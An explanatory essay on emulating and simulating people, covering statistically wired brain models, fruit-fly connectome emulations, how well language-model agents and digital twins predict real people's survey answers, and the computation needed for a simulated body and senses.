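Both human models start from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In the Digital Brain, an average voxel of cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons. Lu and colleagues calculated how many neurons to put in each voxel from a scan that measures its volume of grey matter. Another type of scan tracks water moving along nerve fibres and gives a rough probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. A program then draws individual connections at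 random to fit those probabilities. CerebroSim uses much the same procedure.

The Digital Brain used scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The scans show roughly how much grey matter he has in each place and which regions have fibres between them, but they cannot show which of his neurons connect or in which direction a fibre carries signals. If the program drew the connections again with a different random seed, it would produce a network with the same statistics but different wiring, and his scans would fit both equally well. Neither network would contain Feng's memories if those depend on particular synapses.

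The Digital Brain nevertheless matches Feng's brain scans quite well. The scans used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as it rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. Lu and colleagues adjusted the strength of the model's synapses until its simulated signals followed those recorded from Feng at rest, and reached an average correlation of 0.93 (a perfect match would be 1). They fitted a network of 200 million neurons and used the results to set the parameters of the full-size model. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because they had adjusted the model to match those same signals.

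In a second test, Feng rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures while lying in the scanner. The Digital Brain has no simulated eyes, so instead of showing it the pictures, Lu and colleagues worked out what input its main visual area would need to reproduce Feng's own scans, and supplied that. The rest of the model kept its resting-state settings. Across the whole brain, the correlation with his scans fell to 0.53. The Digital Brain could not form an opinion of the pictures, so a separate statistical model, trained on Feng's real brain activity, predicted his ratings from the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings. This suggests that the large-scale pattern of fibres carries some information about how activity spreads.

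Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations close to the size of the human brain as feasibility tests. On their scales, a brain model falls short of a minimal emulation if its wiring is generated by statistical rules or its neurons lack compartments, however many neurons it has.

### Storing connections or regenerating them

The big practical advantage of generated wiring is that the computer doesn't have to store it. A random number generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same sequence. When a neuron spikes, CerebroSim can derive a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other fixed values, regenerate the neuron's list of targets with their strengths and delays, deliver the spike, and discard the list. The next time the neuron spikes, the program produces the same list.

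In a test on 144 nodes that covered less than 1 percent of the brain's regions, regeneration cut memory use to 21.8 percent of what a standard storage method needed. A more compact index without regeneration cut it to 65 percent. Feng and colleagues do not say whether the run with 100 trillion synapses used regeneration. That run may not have needed it, since its 18,432 nodes had about 10.6 million gigabytes of memory in total, or 106 bytes per synapse, and storing a target, a strength and a delay might take about 12 bytes.

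Regeneration cannot work in the same way for a particular person. It replaces a list of connections with the rule that produced the list, and no known rule produces the connections a person has built up over decades of growth and learning. An emulation would have to store them. At 12 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take 1.2 million gigabytes, not counting any other details of how each synapse works. The method also requires synapses to stay the same. If an emulated person learned something and a synapse grew stronger, the rule would restore the old strength at the next spike unless the program had saved the change.

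Other groups store every synapse from the start. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran such networks on up to 1,024 chips, with about 2.6 trillion synapses in total. They project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They also write that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses, which is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' description of tables listing the neurons that each neuron connects to. In either case, hardware that can store as many synapses as a human brain has is nearly available, but the data describing those synapses is missing.

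### The fruit fly has real wiring

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain that takes its connections from the connectome, a map of the brain's wiring. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million connections. The map does not directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, so the model relies on software that infers this from how the synapse looks in electron microscope images.

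The model does surprisingly well for something so simple. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which neurons respond to taste and are necessary for a fly to start feeding, according to a passage of the paper that Futurism quotes. It also identified pathways for grooming. A separate model of the fly's visual system, by Lappalainen and colleagues, combined the wiring with training on a visual task and predicted how neurons in the living fly respond to motion. Wiring alone evidently contains a good deal of information about what a circuit does, and the human models replace that information with a random draw.

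Eon Systems, the company behind the claimed fly emulation of March 2026, tried to give Shiu's brain model a body. Shiu now works there. The company presented a virtual fly at a neuroscience conference in 2025 and released its video the following March. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program goes through a loop:

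1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few neurons that send commands to the body. One sets forward speed, two steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these commands into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

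Controllers outside the brain model coordinate the simulated fly's walking. Other researchers trained them to imitate a fly's gait, and Eon's researchers modified them slightly. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do much of this coordination, but Eon's system does not simulate them. Eon's researchers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and they use only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. They also concede that the visual activity in their video is "somewhat decorative", since it has little effect on what the fly does.

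*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the newsletter *Preserving Hope*, points out that replacing the brain model with a three-line script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, similarly objects that the body model has its own stabilisers and preset gaits, so it can turn even a noisy, badly timed signal into a step.

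Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's leg muscles, and the combination walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the experiment and quotes Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus, who thinks any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did it.

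The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same training method as Brunton, deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In its own account, Eon mentions imitation and hand-chosen links instead, so the worm experiment may not reproduce Eon's method exactly. The worm experiment still shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests scrambling the connections to see whether the virtual fly behaves just as well. If it does, the behaviour was not due to the wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

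Other projects rely more on the connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated body. The controller's internal connections follow the fly's wiring diagram, but it is also trained, so the scrambled-wiring check matters just as much. *The cyborg fly* (2026) draws on two newer maps that include the nerve cord. Its subtitle reports that reflexes survive the link to an artificial body, while coordination "needs stand-ins". That would fit the earlier work, in which models built from the wiring reproduced short pathways from sensation to response more readily than sustained, coordinated movement.

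### How to test whether an emulation is faithful

Researchers can test a brain model against neural activity they did not use to build it, or put it in a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Zanichelli and colleagues found no agreed standard for either. They think tests should also include interventions, such as silencing particular neurons.

A natural standard for simulated neural activity is the animal's own variation between trials, but measuring it by average squared error can penalize a faithful emulation. Suppose a neuron responds to a flash of light with 10 spikes on average and a standard deviation of 3. A program that always predicts 10 has an average squared error of 3² = 9. If researchers use one recording of the animal to predict another, both vary, and the average squared error is 9 + 9 = 18. A faithful emulation would also score about 18, worse than the program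 that always predicts 10, because it would vary as the animal does. Researchers therefore need to compare the whole spread of responses, including whether neurons vary together. They also need to control for hunger, arousal and recent experience, which otherwise inflate the apparent noise and make the test too easy.

Benchmarks for predicting neural activity are beginning to appear. ZAPBench, for example, uses recordings from the brain of a larval zebrafish to test how well a program forecasts neurons' activity from their recent activity. A shared test lets researchers compare models fairly. But a program could forecast well by learning statistical patterns without reproducing the causes of the activity, and it would then be a simulation in the strict sense. Interventions such as silencing a neuron help expose the difference because they can break the patterns the program learned.

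An embodied Turing test applies the same idea to behaviour. Judges try to tell a simulated animal from a living one when both face the same situations. The dispute over Eon's fly shows that a short video of familiar behaviour is too easy a test. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes that an uploaded fly should respond to new situations as the original would, and that a neuroscientist who looked inside its brain should find realistic activity, such as the moving patch of activity that a fly uses to track which direction it is facing.

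None of these tests is yet possible for a particular human brain at the level of single neurons. The Digital Brain's comparisons with fMRI average over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. Finer recordings of Feng's brain would not help much, because the model's neurons do not correspond to particular neurons in his head.

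## How well do language models stand in for people?

A language-model agent can often predict how a person would answer a survey, especially when given a long interview with that person. It is much worse at predicting what people do with real money. Opinions also usually vary less among a crowd of agents than among the people they represent.

### How an agent works

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. To turn the model into a character, programmers write an ordinary program around it. The program records what happens to the character, chooses which parts of the record to put in each prompt, and turns the model's output into actions.

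Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) described an early and influential design in *Generative Agents*. They put 25 characters in Smallville, a small town resembling the game *The Sims*, and ran the town for two simulated days using the model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The program stored each fact as an entry in John's memory, then added a dated entry for everything he did or saw.

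The list soon became too long for a prompt, so the program had to select from it. This step, retrieval, gave every entry three scores:

- *Recency* fell by 0.5 percent for each simulated hour since the program last used the entry.
- *Importance* was a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking someone on a date got 8.
- *Relevance* measured how close the entry's meaning was to the current situation.

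The program rescaled each of the three scores to between 0 and 1, added them, and put the entries with the highest totals in the prompt. Before rescaling, an entry's recency score fell to 0.995²⁴ ≈ 0.89 after a day without use and to about 0.43 after a week.

Two other steps, reflection and planning, made the characters more coherent. Two or three times a simulated day, the model reflected by drawing general conclusions from the latest 100 entries, which the program stored as new memories. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he passed most often, but with it he chose a fellow student who shared his interest in research. In planning, the model outlined a character's day and then divided it into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Without planning, the model chose Klaus's actions one moment at a time and had him eat lunch at 12, 12:30 and 1.

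### One decision, step by step

In one scene, John has come home early while his son Eddy is out for a short walk. The program decides what John does as follows:

1. The server that runs the town finds Eddy within John's visual range and adds a sentence about the walk to John's memory.
2. The program searches that memory for John's relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. The model summarises the results: Eddy is his son, is composing music for a class, and likes to walk while he thinks about it.
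3. The program sends the model this summary, a description of John, the time and what he has just seen. It asks whether John should react, and how.
4. The model suggests that John could ask about the composition, and the program has it rewrite his plan from that moment.
5. With another prompt, the model writes John's opening question.
6. The program searches Eddy's memory in the same way and has the model write his reply. The two take turns until one of them ends the conversation.

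The program describes John's surroundings to the model in sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen", and ordinary game software moves him along a path. Even so, a short conversation takes many calls to the model. Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars and took several real days.

### From 25 characters to a billion

Smallville's characters passed on news and made plans together. One of them started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and 5 of the 12 she had invited turned up. *Generative Agents* also reports a test in which 100 people ranked characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full program's answers ranked above those from versions without reflection, planning or memory. They also ranked above answers that paid workers had written in character, although these were meant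 only as a basic standard.

Believable answers can still be wrong, and there was no real John Lin to compare with the simulated one. Some characters walked into shops that had closed. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. The characters were also too agreeable. The party's host rarely turned down a suggestion, and the suggestions eventually led her to say she was interested in English literature.

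Later projects used many more agents. *Project Sid* (2024) put up to a thousand in the video game Minecraft and examined how culture and religion spread among them. Each agent ran several modules at once, with a single decision-making step to keep its speech and actions consistent. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), AgentSociety (Piao and colleagues, 2025) had more than 10,000 agents who travelled, worked and spent money in a simulated city.

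*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million users of social networks modelled on X and Reddit. In the simulation, misinformation spread, groups polarised and users followed the herd. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, OASIS saves computation by leaving many users inactive at any moment and handling some actions without the language model.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes Light Society, a system that takes its agents' profiles from the World Values Survey, then has them play trust games and spread opinions through a network. To reduce the computation, small models imitate the answers of a larger model, which is itself imitating people.

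More recent work has focused on cost and realism. In *CityReal* (2026), another city simulation, adjusting the agents to match a target population had a one-time cost of about $248, and running costs then rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) replaced most of the language-model agents with cheap substitutes and reproduced the overall results of eight simulations on a laptop. Calls to the language model cost a few dollars for the entire study. If a crude substitute gives the same overall result, that result can't depend much on what happens inside each agent, so realistic crowd behavior is weak evidence that the individual agents are realistic.

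### Comparing agents with real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built agents of 1,052 American adults to test how well models simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views, which produced about 6,500 words per person. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

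The first analysis used the model GPT-4o and gave a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. The current version of the paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several kinds of information about each person:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
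|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview clearly helps, but relative accuracy overstates how well the agents do. The interview agents score 87 percent (69.4 percent accuracy divided by people's own consistency of 79.5 percent), while giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 percent. Interviews close half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with surveys close two-thirds.

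A program can reach a relative accuracy of 100 percent or more without predicting a person perfectly. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time. Her answers on two occasions will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A program that always gives her usual answer will match her 90 percent of the time, so its relative accuracy will be 90/82, or about 110 percent.

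In the economic games, the extra information did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of agents given both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The agents' choices were closer to profit-maximising than the participants' were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people say they value without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

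### Digital twins and missing variety

In this field, a digital twin is a language-model agent that represents a particular real person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building such twins from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were 72 percent accurate on questions held back for testing, or 88 percent in relative terms.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's own, so a twin that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

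Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers added almost nothing to its accuracy. The twins, which had those answers, scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for a model given 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person.

The answers modestly improved the twins' ability to tell people apart. Across participants, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for agents built from demographic facts alone. Correlation can differ from accuracy because a twin might correctly rate one person as feeling less in control of their life than another and still get both ratings wrong.

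The twins varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers. The twins' average answer to a question was typically about as far from the true average as the average from a poll of ten people would be, and adding more twins would not remove this error.

Some apparent successes may come from the model's training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The simulated twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had learned the published result but not the behaviour behind it.

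Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), a large test of a newer model, had similar results. Researchers made simulated twins of thousands of people who had answered three of Pew's surveys, giving Claude Opus 4.6 each person's demographic details, past votes and answers to an earlier political survey. Across nearly 300 questions, the percentages from the twins differed from the real ones by 12 points on average.

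The twins often exaggerated what was typical of a group. They put the share of Hispanic adults likely to follow the World Cup at 97 percent, when the real share was 43 percent. Their answers also showed too much knowledge. Among the twins, 98 percent could identify a right protected by the First Amendment, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

The twins tended not to give unusual answers. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47 percent of questions had at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, though 5 percent of Americans do. One percent of the twins said they had visited ten or more countries, compared with 13 percent of Americans.

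The twins also lagged behind changes of opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37 to 34 percent among real respondents between January and April 2026, while approval among the twins was 46 percent both times. The model was trained on older text, and the profiles did not include what had happened to people since.

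### The developers' reply

Park and colleagues respond to the "funhouse mirrors" criticism in the current version of their paper. They agree that agents built from demographic facts represent individuals poorly. Such agents matched the answers of a model with no personal information 75 percent of the time, but matched the real person's answers only 61 percent of the time. Agents built from interviews and surveys matched the person more often than they matched that model, 73 percent of the time compared with 64 percent.

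The extra information also made the agents' answers more varied, raising their spread from 70 percent of the human spread to 87 percent. Across eight kinds of distortion, interviews and surveys together closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between demographic agents and real people, but they did not reduce the agents' excessive rationality in economic games.

This improvement is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that hundreds of personal answers barely helped. A better model may explain some of the difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found was 0.23. The choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, as did the interviews and other survey answers. The 19 new studies often put people in situations unlike anything in their twins' data, as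 did the economic games. If this explanation is right, agents are much better at filling gaps in what someone has already described than at predicting how that person will react to something new. Running the 19 studies on the interview agents would test this explanation.

Five of the paper's researchers also have a financial interest in how well language models can stand in for people. Three co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. A fifth co-founded Prior Foundry, which uses AI to simulate populations. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They do not claim that agents can or should replace human participants.

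### What it costs to run one agent

A language model's size is usually given in parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. To generate one token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are the active ones.) A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes ten tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as a person normally speaks, therefore needs about:

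2 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in theory run 500 such agents at once. The 2008 roadmap's estimate for a spiking model of a brain is about half a million times the computing speed that one agent needs.

This calculation leaves out reading, which can take far more computation than writing. The computer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, the same as for each token it writes. A 6,500-word interview is about 8,700 tokens, so reading it takes as much computation as writing for nearly 15 minutes at ten tokens a second. If the agent then answers a survey question with a single word, almost all the computation goes to reading.

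Programs can reduce the computation a prompt requires by saving the results for parts that stay the same, or by shortening the prompt. Peng and colleagues cut the personal data in their prompts to about a tenth of its length and found that the digital twins performed about as well. Large tests are still expensive. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), researchers used only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in one survey because of the cost of the model.

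The calculation also assumes that the agent talks constantly. If it generates text for a total of one hour a day, its average falls to about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. But for an agent like John Lin, the model has to generate more than speech, because it also scores his memories, draws conclusions from them and plans his day.

Batching, or serving many agents at once, makes it easier to use the chip's full speed. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the computer has to fetch all of them from memory for every token. For a single agent writing ten tokens a second, that means moving 2,000 gigabytes a second to do very little arithmetic. If a hundred agents each need their next token at the same moment, one fetch can serve them all. Batching helps less in models where different agents' tokens use different parameters, and the computer still needs separate memory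 for each agent's prompt.

### What these agents are good for

Agents are useful where mistakes do little harm and someone will check the results. Game designers can use them as characters, and researchers can test a questionnaire on them before paying people to answer it. They may also help researchers choose between experiments. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran with both agents and people, effects that were larger among the agents also tended to be larger among people, but the agents' effects were typically about five times too large. A researcher who used those sizes to plan a study would recruit too few participants.

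Simulating individuals may be unnecessary for estimating a population's overall opinions. Pew's researchers note that a model is generally more accurate when asked directly for a group's percentages than when it answers as each member. They used twins anyway to see where the individual answers went wrong. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that needs no interviews or individual training records and can run on a laptop. On opinion surveys, the system got the direction of differences between groups right 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, but the Claude models' estimates were more accurate on new questions.

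Even perfect agreement with a real person's answers would not show that an agent continued that person's mental life, because the tests only compare answers at particular moments. A survey twin does nothing between questions, and every twin uses the same model parameters. Only the text in its prompt links a twin to a particular person, and, as with the diary described earlier, many different people could have produced the same text. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation".

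Smallville's characters come somewhat closer, because the program keeps adding to their memories and their past affects what they do. But each decision depends on which sentences the program happens to retrieve. When someone asked a character called Tom about the Valentine's Day party, he knew what he planned to discuss there but was not sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed the other. People forget things too, but their current mood, habits and half-formed thoughts carry over from one moment to the next without anyone writing them down.

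An interview agent also has to guess much about the person it represents. Park and colleagues found that the two-hour interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the rest, the model had to rely largely on what it had learned about people in general.

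## How much of a body and a world must be computed for one person?

A language-model agent can receive its world as text, but an emulated brain needs signals on millions of nerve fibres. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that convincing input for all the senses would take several hundred teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations a second), and a detailed body about a hundred more. The total is less than a thousandth of their figure for a spiking model of the brain. The estimate is low because the program computes only what the person can sense.

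These figures assume that the emulated person lives at normal speed. At half speed, the body and the world need half as much computing.

### The senses

Vision accounts for nearly all of the total. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on a 2006 estimate by McGuigan for a "graphics Turing test", in which viewers try to tell interactive computer images from reality. The images are rendered by Monte Carlo global illumination, which follows a random sample of light paths as they bounce between surfaces, then averages the results. With too few paths the picture looks grainy, and halving the grain takes four times as many paths. McGuigan estimated that rendering 30 pictures a second would take 518 to 1,037 teraFLOP/s.

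The most exact way to simulate sound divides the air into small cells and solves the equations for pressure waves in each one. The highest audible notes have wavelengths of less than two centimetres, so the cells must be smaller still. A room of 2 × 2 × 2 metres takes up to 16 teraFLOP/s. With the same computation per cubic metre, a classroom of 240 cubic metres would take 480 teraFLOP/s, almost as much as McGuigan's lower figure for vision. Tracing sound along straight lines, as if it were light, takes much less computation.

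The program also has to produce sounds. When a cup hits a table, both surfaces vibrate, and a basic model needs about half a gigaFLOP/s (half a billion operations a second) for each surface point it tracks. A thousand points would take about half a teraFLOP/s, though shortcuts that exploit the limits of human hearing greatly reduce this.

Touch needs faster updates than vision. At 30 updates a second, a finger moving towards a tabletop at 30 centimetres a second could sink a centimetre into the wood before the program applied any resistance, compared with 0.3 millimetres at 1,000 updates a second. Sandberg and Bostrom think realistic touch may need updates at around this higher rate. At each update, the program has to detect what is touching the skin, work out the forces and any change of shape, and add the vibrations that make a surface feel rough or smooth. Sandberg and Bostrom give no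 separate figure for the computing this takes.

Smell changes slowly and gives only a vague sense of place, so a coarse model of chemicals drifting through the air would probably be enough. Deciding which chemicals to include is harder, since humans have about 350 active genes for smell receptors. Taste involves only a handful of receptor types, but the flavour of food also depends on its smell and texture, so a convincing meal might need a finer physical model of the inside of the mouth than of the rest of the room.

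The remaining senses look simple to simulate. Balance depends on gravity and the movement of fluid in the inner ear, which take very little computation to model. Designers could give every object a temperature and activate the skin's heat and cold receptors on contact. They could produce pain by activating pain receptors whenever a force or temperature is too high. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that pain from inflammation may be unnecessary.

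### The body

Besides moving, the simulated body has to generate proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are, which comes from receptors that respond to stretching in muscles and tendons.

A skeleton is easy to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2004 model with 200 rigid bones and over 300 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) that ran on an ordinary workstation. Soft tissue takes much more computation. In 2005, researchers simulated 30 muscles of the upper limb using a mesh of a million tetrahedra. Each frame took 240 seconds on a single processor running at a few gigaFLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied by 20 to cover the body's roughly 600 muscles and estimated that simulating them would take about a hundred teraFLOP/s.

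They do not give the frame rate behind that figure. If the processor ran at 3 gigaFLOP/s, one frame of the whole body takes:

240 × 3 × 10⁹ × 20 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ operations

That comes to 100 teraFLOP/s at 7 frames a second and 430 teraFLOP/s at 30 frames a second. Simulating soft tissue could therefore take nearly as much computation as vision. An emulated person might not need such a detailed simulation, because the brain learns about its muscles only through receptors, and a simpler model could supply the receptors' signals.

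Sandberg and Bostrom think simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones might be enough for a simulated person to feel out of breath or hungry. Whether such models could replace what a living body contributes to feeling is a separate question.

Movement may be harder to simulate than the amount of computation it needs suggests. Standing up requires constant feedback between nerve signals and the mechanics of the body, and much of it passes through the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. Eon's virtual fly avoided this problem because controllers in the body model handled its walking. An emulated person with a generic spinal cord and unfamiliar muscles might have to learn to walk again.

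### The total on current hardware

Sandberg and Bostrom's total for the senses, several hundred teraFLOP/s, is lower than the top of McGuigan's range for vision alone, because they expected more efficient ways of computing light. In 2008, a machine that fast was among the world's leading supercomputers. A single chip in the Colossus cluster now has a theoretical peak of about 1,000 teraFLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. Graphics programs can use only part of that speed, so one person's surroundings might take several chips. Game engines also trace far fewer light paths than McGuigan assumed, often using a trained neural network to remove the grain this leaves in the image.

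The world's share of the total computation depends on the mind that lives in it. At 500 teraFLOP/s, the senses would add 0.05 percent to the roadmap's spiking network, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and about 8 percent to the least demanding brain model described earlier, which needs 6 × 10¹⁵. For a language-model agent that writes ten tokens a second, the same world would take about 250 times as much computation as the mind, which is a good reason to describe the agent's surroundings in text instead.

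### What an eye needs

An emulated person has no eyes to look at a screen, so the program has to compute how much light falls on each receptor in a simulated retina, how the receptors respond, and which spikes the retina sends along the optic nerve. A brain scan would not include the retina, so programmers would have to supply a model of one and connect it to the right nerve fibres.

They could also deliver the signals further along the pathway, where there is less data. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, reports that roughly 10¹⁰ bits of visual data a second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and 10⁴ arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. But skipping a stage saves little computation, because something still has to do that stage's work. Stages beyond the retina are also harder to replace. In the relay between the eye and the cortex, less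 than 10 percent of the synapses carry incoming visual information, and many of the others carry signals from elsewhere in the brain. The optic nerve is a simpler place to connect a simulated world, because its signals travel almost entirely one way.

Computing for receptors saves work because people see sharply only near the centre of gaze. *Foveated rendering* uses this limit: the program computes fine detail where the eye is pointing and much less elsewhere. (The fovea is the small central part of the retina that gives the sharpest sight.)

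The anatomy of the eye suggests how large the saving could be. At the centre of gaze, a person with good sight can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree apart. One eye's view is roughly 160 degrees wide and 135 degrees high, so a picture that sharp everywhere would need about 78 million points. The eye has 6 million cones, the receptors used in daylight, and its optic nerve has about a million fibres. Computing one point per cone would cut the number of points by a factor of 13, and one point per fibre by a factor of 78. The saving in total computation would be smaller, because the program would still have to track the objects in the scene.

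Sandberg and Bostrom expected this approach to lower McGuigan's figure, but it may not lower it much. A high-definition screen has about 2 million pixels, and two optic nerves have about as many fibres. If McGuigan had such a screen in mind, his estimate may be about right for a pair of eyes.

A virtual-reality headset has to track the wearer's eyes with cameras and finish each new image before the wearer notices a blur. An emulation could avoid this delay between eye movement and image. Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the program would have access to every neuron in the simulated brain, so it might predict where the person is about to look.

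People also overlook small changes in an object's length, so the program doesn't need to keep sizes exact when someone only glances at an object. If a two-metre table grows by 3 percent overnight, its owner probably won't see the extra six centimetres, but will find them with a tape measure.

### Do ten bits a second make a cheap world?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech found a much larger gap between the rate at which the senses take in information and the rate at which people act on it. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarises their calculation. Each cone puts out about 270 bits a second, so 6 million cones produce about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second. Human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at about 10 bits a second.

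*Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay by Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown, cites the lower number as a reason to think that simulating experience may take less computation than people assume. If a person uses only 10 bits a second, the program may not need to supply much more.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's figure is the rate at which a person settles the outcome of a task. English text carries about one bit of new information per character, so a typist who enters ten characters a second produces about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder, blinking between keystrokes or twitching a muscle adds nothing to that rate, because the text stays the same. But the typist can still feel all three, and a simulated body would have to generate those signals, so the figure doesn't show how much of a body must be computed.

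The program also can't determine in advance which 10 bits the person will use. Someone reading in a café might next react to a word on the page, their own name at another table, or the smell of burning toast. The program has to supply all three so that the brain can select one. Even if it could read the brain's state beforehand, it could only estimate what would catch the person's attention, since that partly depends on what is around them.

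The number of bits in a result is also a poor measure of the work needed to produce it. Whether it will rain tomorrow is a single bit, but weather services use supercomputers to estimate it.

The finding does support using less detail where the person is not paying attention. Zheng and Meister argue that scenes seem sharp and colourful everywhere partly through an illusion, which arises because people find detail in any blurry patch they look at. *The restless brain* cites estimates that conscious awareness amounts to 100 bits a second or less. If those estimates are right, many errors would go unnoticed. Every optic nerve fibre would still need signals, however little of the result reached awareness.

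### Filling in detail when someone looks

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* suggested saving much more computation by simulating only enough to keep the people inside from noticing anything irregular. The program could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in a highly compressed form. It might need to simulate everyday objects in inhabited places continuously, but it could generate what someone sees through a microscope only when they look.

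Video games already draw only what the player can see, and many create new terrain as the player reaches it. A program can also generate the grain of a wooden door from a short rule each time someone looks closely, and the grain will be the same every time. CerebroSim regenerates connections from a seed in a similar way. Neither method can reproduce later changes, so the program has to store them. If someone carves their initials into the door, for example, the rule will not recreate the carving.

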